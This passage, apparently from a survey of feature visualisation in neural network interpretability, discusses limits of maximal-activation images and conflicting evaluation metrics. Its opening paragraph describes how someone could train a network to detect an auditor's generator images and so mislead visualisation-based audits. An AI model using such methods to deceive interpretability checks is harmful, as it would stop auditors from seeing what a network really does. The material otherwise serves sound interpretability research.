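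These experiments used hand-designed priors, and the detector kept working when the researchers turned off the random transformations in the search. A learned prior would make the manipulation harder because its images are closer to photographs. Units that respond only to unusually high activations would have no effect on a search that stays within the normal range. But anyone who knew which generator an auditor planned to use could train a detector on that generator's images. Deliberate manipulation is a minor concern for researchers studying a network they trained themselves, but it matters more when an outside auditor has to rely on a network that someone else supplied.

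### How much can the best image reveal?

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what researchers can reliably infer from any such image. Suppose a researcher knows which inputs give a neuron its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. If the researcher guesses the midpoint of those two activations for every other input, no guess will be wrong by more than half the range between them. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error.

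A neuron with one input between 0 and 1 shows why. One such neuron stays at its minimum until the input reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to its maximum at 1. Another rises from its minimum at 0 to its maximum at 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum at 0 and a maximum at 1, but their responses at 0.5 differ by the whole range, so any single guess of the response there is wrong by at least half that range for one of them.

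The proof covers a worst case, and people in the experiments did predict better than chance. Real neurons may behave more regularly than that worst case. Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 84 units that an earlier study had tested with people. Units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A measure of how straight the whole search path was had no relation to how easy the units were to interpret.

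A simple prior can make the image more informative. For a linear neuron, an image optimised with clipping alone shows only the sign of each weight, while one optimised with an L2 penalty also shows the weights' relative sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction reliable for functions of this kind.

### Realism, activation and prediction

Researchers judge visualisations by how real they look, how strongly they excite the neuron and how well they help people predict its behaviour. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

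Scoring images by how strongly they activate the neuron favours weak priors, because restricting a search can never raise the highest activation it can reach. Strong priors do better when images are scored on realism, even if those priors ignore the neuron. A generator that returned any sharp photograph of the right class would score well on realism without showing what the neuron detects in it. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their comparison for this reason.

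Measures of realism can rank the same methods differently. For images made to visualise DenseNet121, Görgün and colleagues found that DeepInversion had a better (lower) FID than VITAL when they computed it from DenseNet121's own features (0.20 against 0.27), but a worse one when they used ResNet50's features (93.26 against 79.40). CLIP recognised 58.70% of VITAL's images and 10.00% of DeepInversion's.

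High confidence doesn't show that an image is accurate either. ResNet50 gave photographs of tigers a probability of 86.3% for "tiger" and 13.6% for "tiger cat". It gave VITAL's images almost the same probabilities, so they reproduced the network's usual uncertainty between the two animals. DeepInversion's images received 99.8% for "tiger", a higher probability than real tigers received, but did not reproduce that uncertainty.

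How well an image helps people predict a neuron's activation depends on the task. People shown a realistic cow on grass for the grass neuron will do well at choosing between whole photographs as long as cows and grass appear together, but they will do badly at judging whether covering the cow or the grass would lower the activation more. The covered-photograph task could therefore show that a learned prior has added a cow the neuron ignores, which neither a realism score nor the neuron's activation would reveal.
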